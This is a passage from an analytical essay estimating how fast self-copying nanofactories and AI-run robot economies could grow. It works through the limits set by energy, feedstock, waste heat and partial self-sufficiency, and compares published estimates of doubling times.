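At 4 kilograms every three hours, making a factory and its collectors would take just over four days in the first case and about a month in the second. Thirty doublings would take four months or two and a half years, compared with 19 days for factories alone. These times leave out the cooling plant, the wiring and overnight power storage. But they could be too long, because Phoenix deliberately chose a high figure for the energy needed per kilogram. At the 100 megajoules per kilogram that Freitas uses in his 2000 paper, the factory would need about a fifth as much power, and the two doubling times would fall to about a day and about a week.

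selenite0 therefore seems to be right that most of the work would go into support equipment. He went on to argue that the first self-copying system would be an "existence proof, not a transformative device", because it would be slow and couldn't compete with specialised factories until its makers had gained much more experience. That depends more on what the system can make than on how quickly it multiplies. A doubling time of a month would still be extraordinary. Phoenix had also told him that even a year would not be enough time to make policy, and a two-and-a-half-year expansion doesn't leave much more. Their exchange also touched on a factory that can make nearly all of its parts but not quite all, which may slow things down far more than a heavy cooling plant.

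### How much power the copies would need

Existing electricity supplies could run the first copies but would soon fall short. A large power station producing 1 gigawatt can run 5,000 of Phoenix's factories. Starting from one factory and doubling every 15 hours, the owner would have that many in less than eight days. Five days later there would be a million, drawing 200 gigawatts, the output of 200 such power stations.

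The 200 kilowatts come from an estimate of 10,000 zeptojoules for each atom placed (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules). The chemistry itself accounts for only about a tenth of this. Friction could take around 4,000 zeptojoules and computation another 1,000, and Phoenix added the rest to be conservative. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so

10,000 × 10⁻²¹ J × 5 × 10²⁵ = 5 × 10⁸ J, or about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram

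Cooling raises this to at most about 250 kilowatt-hours. Phoenix calculates that a 1-gigawatt station could supply the energy to build about 12,000 nanofactories a day, and concludes that there could be enough for the world's population within a few months. At that rate, one station would take more than 450 years to supply two billion households, and finishing in 100 days would require nearly 1,700 stations. His conclusion could hold only if the power supply multiplies along with the factories, in which case the longer doubling times apply again.

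Using the factories would take even more energy than building them. If two billion households each made 4,400 kilograms of goods a year at Phoenix's figure of 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, they would need about 140 terawatts, roughly 12 times the world's rate of energy use in 1998. With the desert sunlight Phoenix assumes, solar collectors would have to cover nearly 1.5 million square kilometres, about twice the area of Texas. With the sunlight Freitas assumes, they would have to cover 11 million square kilometres, more than the area of the United States.

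Freitas expects goods from his household machine to cost about $1 a kilogram in total, so it must be far more efficient than Phoenix's factory. At Freitas's electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, power for Phoenix's factory would cost $14 a kilogram, not counting cooling. That hardly matters for something valuable, such as a computer, but the cost of energy might keep the nanofactory from replacing ordinary production of cheap, heavy things like building materials or food.

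### Feedstock

Carbon is plentiful, but the factory needs it as a suitable, clean molecule. A million of Phoenix's factories running continuously would use at least 32,000 tonnes of feedstock a day. The supply would have to double every time the number of factories doubled, and ordinary chemical plants can't grow that fast.

Freitas suggests piping propane or acetylene into homes. Propane cost about 90 cents a kilogram delivered to American homes in 2005. Acetylene is more convenient for building diamond but cost around $18 a kilogram, mainly because the law required special tanks to transport it safely. Electricity equal to the energy in a kilogram of acetylene's bonds would cost only about $1.85, so making acetylene where it is used could be much cheaper. Phoenix likewise suggests that a nanofactory could build compact chemical plants to supply itself. This would avoid the wait for ordinary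 plants, but the factories would have to copy the chemical plants as well as themselves.

Rare ingredients could cause longer delays. The rule in Freitas's 2000 paper is that a shortage multiplies the copying time by

(share of the element in the machine) / (share of it in the raw material)

The nanomachine designs he examined contain up to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body, which he used to represent living matter, contains about 0.2 per cent. A machine that fed on living matter could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself because it would have to gather enough sulphur. This is an extreme case, since he was studying runaway machines that use whatever material they find. A nanofactory's owners can buy sulphur or choose a design that doesn't need it. Phoenix's factory is nearly all carbon and hydrogen, with perhaps a few micrograms of metal per kilogram, although its products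 may need larger amounts of other elements.

### Where the doubling stops

No population of machines can double forever. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists four conditions for continued exponential growth. The machines need abundant materials, energy and information, somewhere to put their waste and heat, enough room to copy and move, and freedom from excessive losses or outside restrictions. When one of these runs short, growth often follows an S-shaped curve, which the logistic equation describes:

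growth per day = R × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of machines, R is their unrestricted growth rate and K is the number their surroundings can support. Growth is almost exponential while N is small. When N reaches half of K, each machine copies itself at half the rate R.

Lack of room can end exponential growth early. If hexagonal factories stand side by side on the Moon and use only the ground beneath them, those in the middle are soon surrounded and can't place more copies. After about five generations, only factories at the edge can reproduce, and the total grows roughly with the square of time. Owners can delay this by starting at many separate sites, or avoid it by shipping new factories elsewhere.

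Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates that human machinery could release about 10¹⁵ watts before seriously disturbing the climate, a figure he calls fairly liberal. That is a little over half a per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth and about 80 times the power people used in 1998. That limit would allow around five billion of Phoenix's factories to run continuously, or 100 kilowatts for each of ten billion people.

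In his paper on runaway machines, Freitas calculates that a microscopic machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert all the carbon in living things into copies of itself in a little over two hours if nothing slowed the doubling. Limiting the warming from the machines' heat to about 4°C would stretch this to around 20 months. Faster copying would produce more heat and make the machines easier to detect.

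The heat limit also provides a check on the estimate that the US capital stock could be replaced in a week. If the United States used the whole world's allowance of 10¹⁵ watts for seven days, at Phoenix's energy use per tonne, it could make about 1.2 billion tonnes of goods, or roughly three and a half tonnes per American. That is less than the weight of two large cars, and it would have to include each person's share of every house, bridge and highway. The estimate therefore requires much more efficient machines, much lighter products or both. Lighter products are plausible, since Freitas expects diamond-like materials to make a car about ten times lighter. Works in Progress adds that nobody with this technology would rebuild everything to the old specifications.

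Solar power should allow more production than nuclear or fossil energy before heat becomes a problem. Nuclear and fossil energy release extra heat, while the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight that falls on a solar collector anyway. However, solar power needs a lot of land.

People might also insist on a much lower limit than the climate requires. Freitas mentions 10¹³ watts, about the world's energy use when he was writing. That limit would leave 1 kilowatt per person, enough for a family of four to run one of Phoenix's factories for a little under half an hour a day.

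## Factories that can make only part of themselves

Most of the doubling times so far assume that a factory can make everything its copy needs except feedstock. Real machines fall far short of this. Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make. Freitas and Zachary (1981) apply the idea to matter, energy and information, so a fully closed factory can shape every material it contains, power the work and control it without help. A factory that engineers control by radio isn't fully closed, even if it makes all its own parts. A fully closed factory must also make enough of each part, and quickly enough.

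The answer also depends on what the factory starts with. The mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the first serious theory of self-copying machines, noted that the problem disappears if the starting parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. They propose harder milestones, in which a system copies itself from finished parts, then from feedstock, and eventually from raw materials.

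Yudkowsky likewise says that a system might make 25, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. He therefore doubts that one country would suddenly have self-copying machines while its rivals had nothing similar.

### How bought-in parts limit growth

Let c be closure measured by value. Each dollar's worth of factory then contains 1 − c dollars of outside parts, so a dollar of outside parts supports

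1/(1 − c) dollars of factory

Each dollar of outside parts is enough to build $10 of factories at 90 per cent closure and $100 at 99 per cent. In an invented example, an owner starts with $1 million of factories that could double every month, and suppliers can deliver $1 million of outside parts a month.

| Closure | Most the owner can add each month | Doubling stops after | Factories after two years |
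|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 million | 4 months | $216 million |
| 99% | $100 million | 7 months | $1.8 billion |
| 99.9% | $1 billion | 10 months | $15 billion |
| 100% | no limit | – | $16.8 trillion |

At 99 per cent closure, the owner has $128 million of factories after seven months. Doubling again would require $1.28 million of outside parts, more than the suppliers can deliver. From then on, while deliveries stay constant, the factories grow by a fixed amount each month, however fast they could copy themselves. If deliveries rise by 5 per cent a year, the monthly additions do too. Higher closure lets the owner build more factory from each delivery, but until closure is complete, the long-run growth rate is still limited to that of the outside supply.

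Partial closure can still be very valuable. In the example, 99 per cent closure turns $1 million into $1.8 billion in two years, and an owner who needs only common chips may find plenty for sale. But a supplier or government could stop the whole expansion by withholding the 1 per cent that the factories cannot make.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. It would start as a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would strip-mine the surrounding soil, extract the useful elements, make parts from them and assemble new machinery under a roof of solar cells. The group assumed, as a trial figure, that the seed could make its own mass in a year.

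They then asked how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the number of kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery is

R = (share of the element in the machinery) / (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

The group assumed that the factory would recover 93 per cent of each element. Lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron, so machinery that was half iron would need only 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery for its iron. But the soil has only 14 parts per million of copper, so machinery that was 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms for its copper. The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, so the total amount needed depends on the element that is scarcest relative to the factory's needs.

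| Assumed composition of the factory | Elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler mix based on US consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The group's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, the factory could reach 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few per cent required 10 to 1,000 times as much. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of the factory on the Moon and send the rest from Earth as "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary expect these to be items that are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

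Importing some parts from Earth is sensible for the first few copies but not for a very large expansion. Freitas and Zachary calculate that after 18 years of uninterrupted growth, the factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. If 5 per cent of that had to come from Earth, rockets would have to deliver 200 million tons a year, or about eight million Apollo payloads.

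The percentages are also for chemical elements, and having the right elements is much easier than having the right parts. Engineers who find a part the factory can't make have to add a machine for it, and that machine may contain new parts that the factory can't make either. Suppose making each kind of part requires, on average, r new kinds. If r stays the same as the list of parts grows, the final list is 1/(1 − r) times as long as the first. The list doubles if r is 0.5, grows tenfold if r is 0.9, and never ends if r is 1 or more. An industrial economy makes all its own machines, but Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient one could be.

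### RepRap

The engineer Adrian Bowyer started RepRap at the University of Bath in 2004 to develop a cheap 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, which considers a machine for the Moon, treats nearly complete closure as the most critical issue. Bowyer thought a machine on Earth didn't need it. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) explains that almost every living thing depends on other species, as clover needs bees to reproduce. RepRap would print the parts, people would assemble them, and in return they would get a machine that made useful things. By contrast, a robot built in 2003 could assemble a copy of itself in 135 seconds, but only from ready-made subsystems.

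The first copy worked as well as its parent, and on 29 May 2008 it finished printing a part of its own. The machine made 48 per cent of its parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13 per cent with them included. Some users raised the first figure to 57 per cent by replacing the ball bearings with simpler ones. Sells (2009), in *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, explains that the share was fairly low partly because the design used modular and redundant parts to make development easier. The RepRap project's website later gave a figure of 70 per cent, and the project hoped that future versions would print their own circuitry, though not the chips.

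Bowyer expected self-copying to beat fast conventional production. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) quotes an example in which a moulding machine makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour, while a RepRap makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. After 18 days there would be 262,144 RepRaps, which together could make more combs a day than the moulding machine.

The number of machines grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling every three months. The second version of the printer could make a full set of its plastic parts in about 58 hours, so printing time alone would have allowed doubling more than 30 times as fast. But owners also had to buy the other parts, assemble the machine and find somebody who wanted another one. Jones and colleagues based their minimum estimate of 3,000 machines on sales of electronics kits. They couldn't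 tell how many of the 4,500 were true copies, because several companies sold laser-cut printers based on the same design.

Hackaday concluded that the number of RepRaps might never grow exponentially, but the number and quality of designs could. RepRap is weak evidence about nanofactories because its printers made only plastic parts and relied on volunteers. But it shows that copying speed can matter little when people must supply and assemble the remaining parts.

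### Whether self-sufficiency is worth having

Even if engineers could design a fully closed factory, it might be an expensive way to make things. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) argues that people expect too much self-sufficiency from future technology. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Since then people have specialised and traded over ever longer distances, and Hanson credits this worldwide division of labour with making us rich. Specialists who work near one another improve so much faster that the gains outweigh the cost of shipping parts around the world.

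He thinks futurists overlook this because human minds evolved in self-sufficient tribes, so people unconsciously imagine a future that is self-sufficient too. He sees this mistake in forecasts of nanofactories, space colonies and artificial intelligence. The explanation is plausible, but it can't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

Hanson also argued that precise control of atoms could make factory equipment cheap, but a machine that can make anything would also need to work out a production process for every new design, including quality control, waste disposal and recovery from errors. He thought this would take AI far beyond what existed in 1999. That objection was reasonable then, but it is much weaker if AI is much better by the time the nanofactory arrives.

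He accepts that self-sufficient production is physically possible but asks whether people would choose it. He expects small isolated producers to improve, but he expects producers who trade to improve too and stay far ahead. So he thinks manufacturing may become steadily more precise and automated without a sudden revolution.

Yudkowsky replies that molecular manufacturing can do the work of its own suppliers. A car maker needs thousands of suppliers because a car contains thousands of precisely shaped parts. A machine that builds from atoms needs only a few kinds of input, which are perfectly uniform and available all around it. This is a good answer to the argument about trade in parts, but a weaker one to the argument about specialists, who might still trade designs even if nobody shipped components.

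They returned to the question in 2008, when Hanson republished selections from the essay. Yudkowsky pointed out that most computers use general-purpose chips, even though specialised chips would do many jobs faster and sending data to them would cost almost nothing. Hanson replied that both computing and manufacturing were well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew in which direction new conditions would change them.

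Hanson thought personal computers had spread because they spared people the administrative trouble of sharing a large machine, even though the computing itself cost more. He also thought people had generalised too much from that case. "There is no general law of increasingly local production", he wrote in a passage quoted in the Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)*, and computing was itself becoming less local. His paper on nanotechnology scenarios sets out what general-purpose factories would need to outcompete specialised ones. They would use more time, energy and materials, so they would have to save enough on design and retooling, and be cheap enough to mass-produce, to make up the difference. To work in people's homes, they would also have to diagnose and repair nearly all their own faults.

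Hanson's argument seems strong as a prediction about ordinary markets but weaker as a limit on growth. Closure is about what a factory *can* make, and its owner may still buy whatever is cheaper elsewhere. Being able to do without suppliers matters most when they run short or refuse to sell. Inefficiency may not matter much if the factory can still double quickly. A self-sufficient factory with a tenth of a specialised plant's output could catch up in 3.3 doublings, or about three weeks if it doubles weekly. However, if it is also ten times slower at making its own parts, each doubling takes ten weeks and catching up takes about 33 weeks.

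### The last one per cent

Phoenix told selenite0 in 2004 that completing the last 1 per cent of closure in an automated system would cut the cost per feature at least a thousandfold. He did not show the calculation, but simple arithmetic gives the conditions under which this could be true. Suppose a factory can make 99 per cent of its copy, by value at market prices, and that making a part itself costs a fraction k of the market price. As a fraction of the market price of the whole factory, a copy then costs

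0.01 + 0.99k with 99 per cent closure, and k with full closure

| Cost of a self-made part (k) | Saving from the last 1% |
|---|---|
| 1/10 of the market price | 1.09 times cheaper |
| 1/100 | 2 times |
| 1/1,000 | 11 times |
| 1/100,000 | 1,000 times |

Phoenix's figure therefore requires self-made parts that cost about a hundred-thousandth of what they cost now. That is conceivable for advanced chips, if Freitas is right that a nanofactory could make goods for about $1 a kilogram, but impossible for steel beams. The table also shows why the last part could matter so much. With 99 per cent closure, a copy can never become more than 100 times cheaper, because the owner still has to buy the chip.

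selenite0, who expected the first closed system to be only an existence proof, thought specialised factories would keep the advantage of using the best mix of elements for each product. In terms of the formula, k might start near 1, where completing closure saves almost nothing. Phoenix worried that earlier, gradual progress would mislead people into thinking that change could never come faster. The two views are compatible if k starts high and later falls a long way, so much of the disagreement is about how long that takes.

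If the factories made all their own parts, that could also remove the limit on growth without making each factory any cheaper, but only if they could still copy themselves quickly. Suppose the owner in the earlier example stops buying chips and adds a chip plant so large and slow that the factories double only once a year. After two years, the owner would have $4 million of factories instead of $1.8 billion, and would need about 14 years to overtake a rival who kept buying chips.

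## How fast robot factories could grow

An industrial economy already makes all its own machines, but it needs many millions of people to do it. If AI and robots could do their work, the whole economy would become one large self-copying factory, with full closure and plenty of finished designs. This version of the question has the best data, because governments publish detailed figures on what factories cost, produce and buy from one another. It also isolates production almost entirely from the other limits, because researchers assume that AI supplies all the planning and control needed, then ask how quickly ordinary machinery could make more of itself.

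In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They wrote the paper for Forethought and call it a rough research note. They expect the loop to start after AI has begun to automate AI research, and to run more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but manufacturing the first few million robots would take years.

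### Directed workers, robot factories and nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each person, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, and according to a forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, it could happen within a few years.

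| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average for their firm |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People move to physical work after AI takes over office jobs |

These multiply to 12, which they round down to ten. The estimate seems too high. Good workers are part of why some firms do well, so multiplying the first two gains probably counts some of the same advantage twice. The threefold gain from better organisation is also hard to reconcile with US data in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong by the researcher Damon Binder. A plant at the 90th percentile makes only about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than an average plant, and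 Binder assumes AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Ten times the output would also require far more steel, electricity and machines, which better instructions can't supply.

Once people are working about as efficiently as they can, robots gradually replace them, until robots can do every physical job, including making more robots. A large group of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, rather than a single robot copying itself.

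Small machines generally copy themselves faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the machines to shrink until they reach nanotechnology. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this last stage atomically precise manufacturing. In this account, nanofactories arrive at the end of a long industrial expansion rather than suddenly in one laboratory.

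### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first robot doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so factories would take about two years to produce new buildings and equipment worth as much as those they already had.

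The paper gives both figures in billions, but they should be in trillions. Manufacturing value added was $2.65 trillion in 2022, according to Opportimes (2026), which uses Commerce Department data, and $2.9 trillion in 2025, according to Thomas's *U.S. Production*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. Factories for nondurable goods such as chemicals and food had $2.8 trillion of capital in 2022, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, so $5.4 trillion is a believable total for all factories. The error doesn't affect the two-year estimate because both figures are off by the same factor.

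A more important issue is that value added includes employees' pay (FRED, *Real Value Added by Industry*, 2026), which nobody can reinvest unless machines replace the employees cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar think that labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They then allow for AI management shortening the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

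Factories also depend on power stations, mines and railways, which the $5.4 trillion figure excludes. All private business capital in the United States came to $33.7 trillion that year, according to FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). An automated economy could do without many of the shops and offices in that total, but it would need more power stations.

The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that ran day and night at the pace of a very good labourer might do six times as much work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

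Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate of the doubling time because today's robot price includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If a company normally spreads that cost over ten years, but the number of robots doubles every year, each year's robots have to cover about ten times as much of it. They think a doubling time of two years would be manageable. Removing the pay of human engineers and managers, which is perhaps half the cost of a robot, brings the doubling time back to about one year. They trust this method less than the comparison of factory output and cost.

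The main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong, while the last doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

### Payback time and doubling time

A machine's payback time is how long it takes to earn back its cost. This can be very different from a doubling time, though people sometimes treat the two as the same.

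In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects a fully automated economy to double only about once a year. Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. If the number of robots doubled that quickly, there would be about 400 times as many after a year. Growth would be slower because the six-week figure leaves out the buildings, tools and materials the robot uses, which would also have to double. The $30 wage also reflects a shortage of human workers, so it would fall as robots multiplied.

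Waiting adds a further delay, because a half-built factory produces nothing. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows this with a very simple economy. Let a be the amount of new capital that each unit of working capital makes per year, and let L be the wait, in years, before new capital starts to work. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. If the whole production system, including factories and power supply, has a payback time of 1/a, the doubling times are:

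| Payback time | No wait | Half-year wait | One-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 36 weeks | 51 weeks | 64 weeks |
| Six weeks | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | 22 weeks |

If new equipment starts work at once, as the parts of Freitas's machines do, the system doubles before it has paid for itself. If new equipment takes half a year to start work, making the system almost nine times as productive makes it double only about three and a half times as fast. Very short doubling times therefore require very fast construction as well as good robots.

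### Measuring a whole economy

Binder avoids many of the problems with payback times by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment.

An economy with a single industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and d dollars of worn-out equipment, and requires k dollars of equipment in total. If the owners reinvest everything that is left, the growth rate is

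g = (1 − a − d)/k

In an invented example, a is 0.50, d is 0.05 and k is 0.75. The owners can reinvest 45 cents of each dollar, so the economy grows at 60 per cent a year and doubles in about 14 months. With 402 industries, the growth rate is calculated for the mix that can grow fastest without any industry running short of what it buys from the others. Von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

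Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and because more factories are little use without more workers. Binder assumes that robots and AI remove the shortage of workers, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the main costs one at a time. Converted from its growth rates, the doubling times in years are:

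| Costs included so far | Today's operating hours | Day and night, normal downtime | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Waiting for construction | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, and data centres make up 0.5 per cent. Even if both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, an economy working day and night would double in about a year and a half. Most of the work goes into construction, machinery and metals, with machinery rising from 1 to 17 per cent of output.

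How much people consume matters much more. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people consume a large part of the extra output. Binder thinks competition between companies and countries would push them to reinvest more than the model implies. That is plausible in an arms race, but less so in a peaceful democracy whose voters want some of the benefits now.

Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from economic theory that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. The weakest step in Binder's estimate is the assumption that AI able to do office work will soon be able to do all the physical work too. Nobody can test that with tables from 2017. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) made the same point, that Binder's work shows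 an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is.

Under Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument, the tasks that people still have to do would hold back everything else. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is correct, but production could grow that much only if the workers could learn the remaining tasks and were willing to move. Twentyfold growth is only a little more than four doublings, so engineers would have to automate those tasks too by then for growth to continue.

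### The first doubling would be slower

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and houses for this purpose and too few machine-tool makers. Tearing down unneeded buildings and reusing the parts would save a few months at most, because most of the buildings are still in use and houses make poor factories.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to change the mix of industries without reducing anyone's consumption. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy grows slowest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the country reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to start working, energy production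 doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If it reinvests 30 per cent and new capital takes a year to start working, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

These calculations assume a planner who knows from the first day which industries to expand. Real investors would bid against one another for the same machine tools and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. The first doubling of the whole physical economy seems more likely to take a few years than one year.

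### How quickly companies could make the first robots

A separate study from the research group Epoch AI leaves out robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, suppose instead that robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual jobs, and that human managers and workers rush to produce them. They start from production in 2025:

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | After a surge in demand |
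|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | no estimate |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 10–16 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 10–16 months |

They consider the humanoid trend unreliable because it starts from so few machines, which customers buy mostly for research and marketing. The last column is based on earlier emergencies. US fighter production, for example, grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War boom and 2.8 a year during it, so its yearly growth factor became 2.2 times as large. In the cases they think most comparable, the growth factor became between 1.4 and 2.2 times as large.

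The range leaves out two of their cases. Growth in American synthetic rubber sped up by a factor of about 4.7, while growth in small piloted drones after the invasion of Ukraine sped up by a factor of only about 1.2. The drones are the only robots among these examples, which is a reason to be cautious about the faster rates.

Denain and Rivière expect new robot factories to take six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a large project, but well within the abilities of a big industrial country.

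Components would run short sooner. A humanoid has 20 to 40 precision reducers, gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one type a year. At six per robot, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025, if nobody else bought any. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are much less scarce. Reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making, so Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold.

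They expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If the surge came then, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, which would mean doubling every six to eight months. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Todd (2025), in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, estimates that converted car factories might reach a billion robots a year in under five years. Getting from 10 million to a billion in the two years after 2030 would require doubling every three and a half months, which seems very unlikely while people still do most of the work.

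### How much faster later doublings could be

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as companies make more of them. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the cost of a robot would halve after the number of robots had doubled one to five times, or three times if robots followed the pattern of the whole economy. Robots that cost half as much to make can build copies of themselves twice as fast.

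If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. If this pattern continued forever, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so the pattern must fail at some point.

Davidson and Hadshar's own calculation has the same problem. They suppose that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. At that number, the doubling time would fall to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the experience curve. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, and the curves cover only the robots, not the buildings and power stations they need.

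In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction to set an upper bound on how fast robots could double their numbers. Fruit flies can double in days under ideal conditions, and larger animals with more capable brains, such as rats, can double in weeks. A reader on LessWrong thought these rates should be a lower bound, since there is no reason to expect evolution to have found the fastest possible design. The reader is right that an animal can show only that a speed is possible. However, flies and rats eat complicated molecules that other living things have made, whereas robot factories would need steelworks to be built, so the comparison is too loose to set a limit in either direction.

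Binder estimates a smaller improvement without new technology. Automated factories would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and their owners could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also return to older production methods. If labour had been free, American methods from 1947 would have allowed growth more than twice as fast as those from 2017, because companies spent heavily on labour-saving machines after 1947. Binder thinks these changes together could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

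One commenter on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year, or in five weeks if engineers made everything five times smaller and ran it continuously. Most processes speed up as the parts shrink, although heating and electric motors are exceptions. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to end in nanotechnology for the same reason, since its theoretical doubling times are hours or days.

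The estimates are hard to compare directly because they describe the doubling of different things:

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots and factories, at first | about 1 year, perhaps a few |
| Binder | US energy production, first doubling | about 4 years |
| Binder | Fully automated economy, 2017 methods | about 1 year if it reinvests everything |
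| Binder | Fully automated economy, improved methods | 4–8 months |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly production of established robots | 10–16 months |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly production of four-legged robots | 5–8 months |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots, near physical limits | days or weeks |

The robot industry can double quickly while it is small, because it takes parts and power from a much larger economy. Six doublings would bring humanoid production to about a million a year without much effect on the supply of electricity or steel. Doubling the whole economy's physical output is a far bigger change.

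### Objections to fast growth

Building in a hurry is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling every five months would mean finishing factories in weeks instead of one or two years, perhaps 50 times faster. Binder's tables include the waiting time, but not overtime pay, rushed mistakes or the higher prices suppliers charge when demand is high. The detailed version in the third part of the series also leaves out order backlogs for items such as turbines and transformers, because a backlog isn't part of the time needed to build one. Leaving them out is fair for steady growth but questionable for the first few years, when orders would rise suddenly.

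Industry averages can hide a shortage of a single component. In comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought advanced computer chips might be the main limit, because making them requires very complicated equipment that takes a long time to produce. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, but accepted that the tables might conceal a bottleneck inside a larger industry. A component that accounts for little of the cost can still limit production if nothing works without it. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to produce in quantity, which would help if they were good enough for robots.

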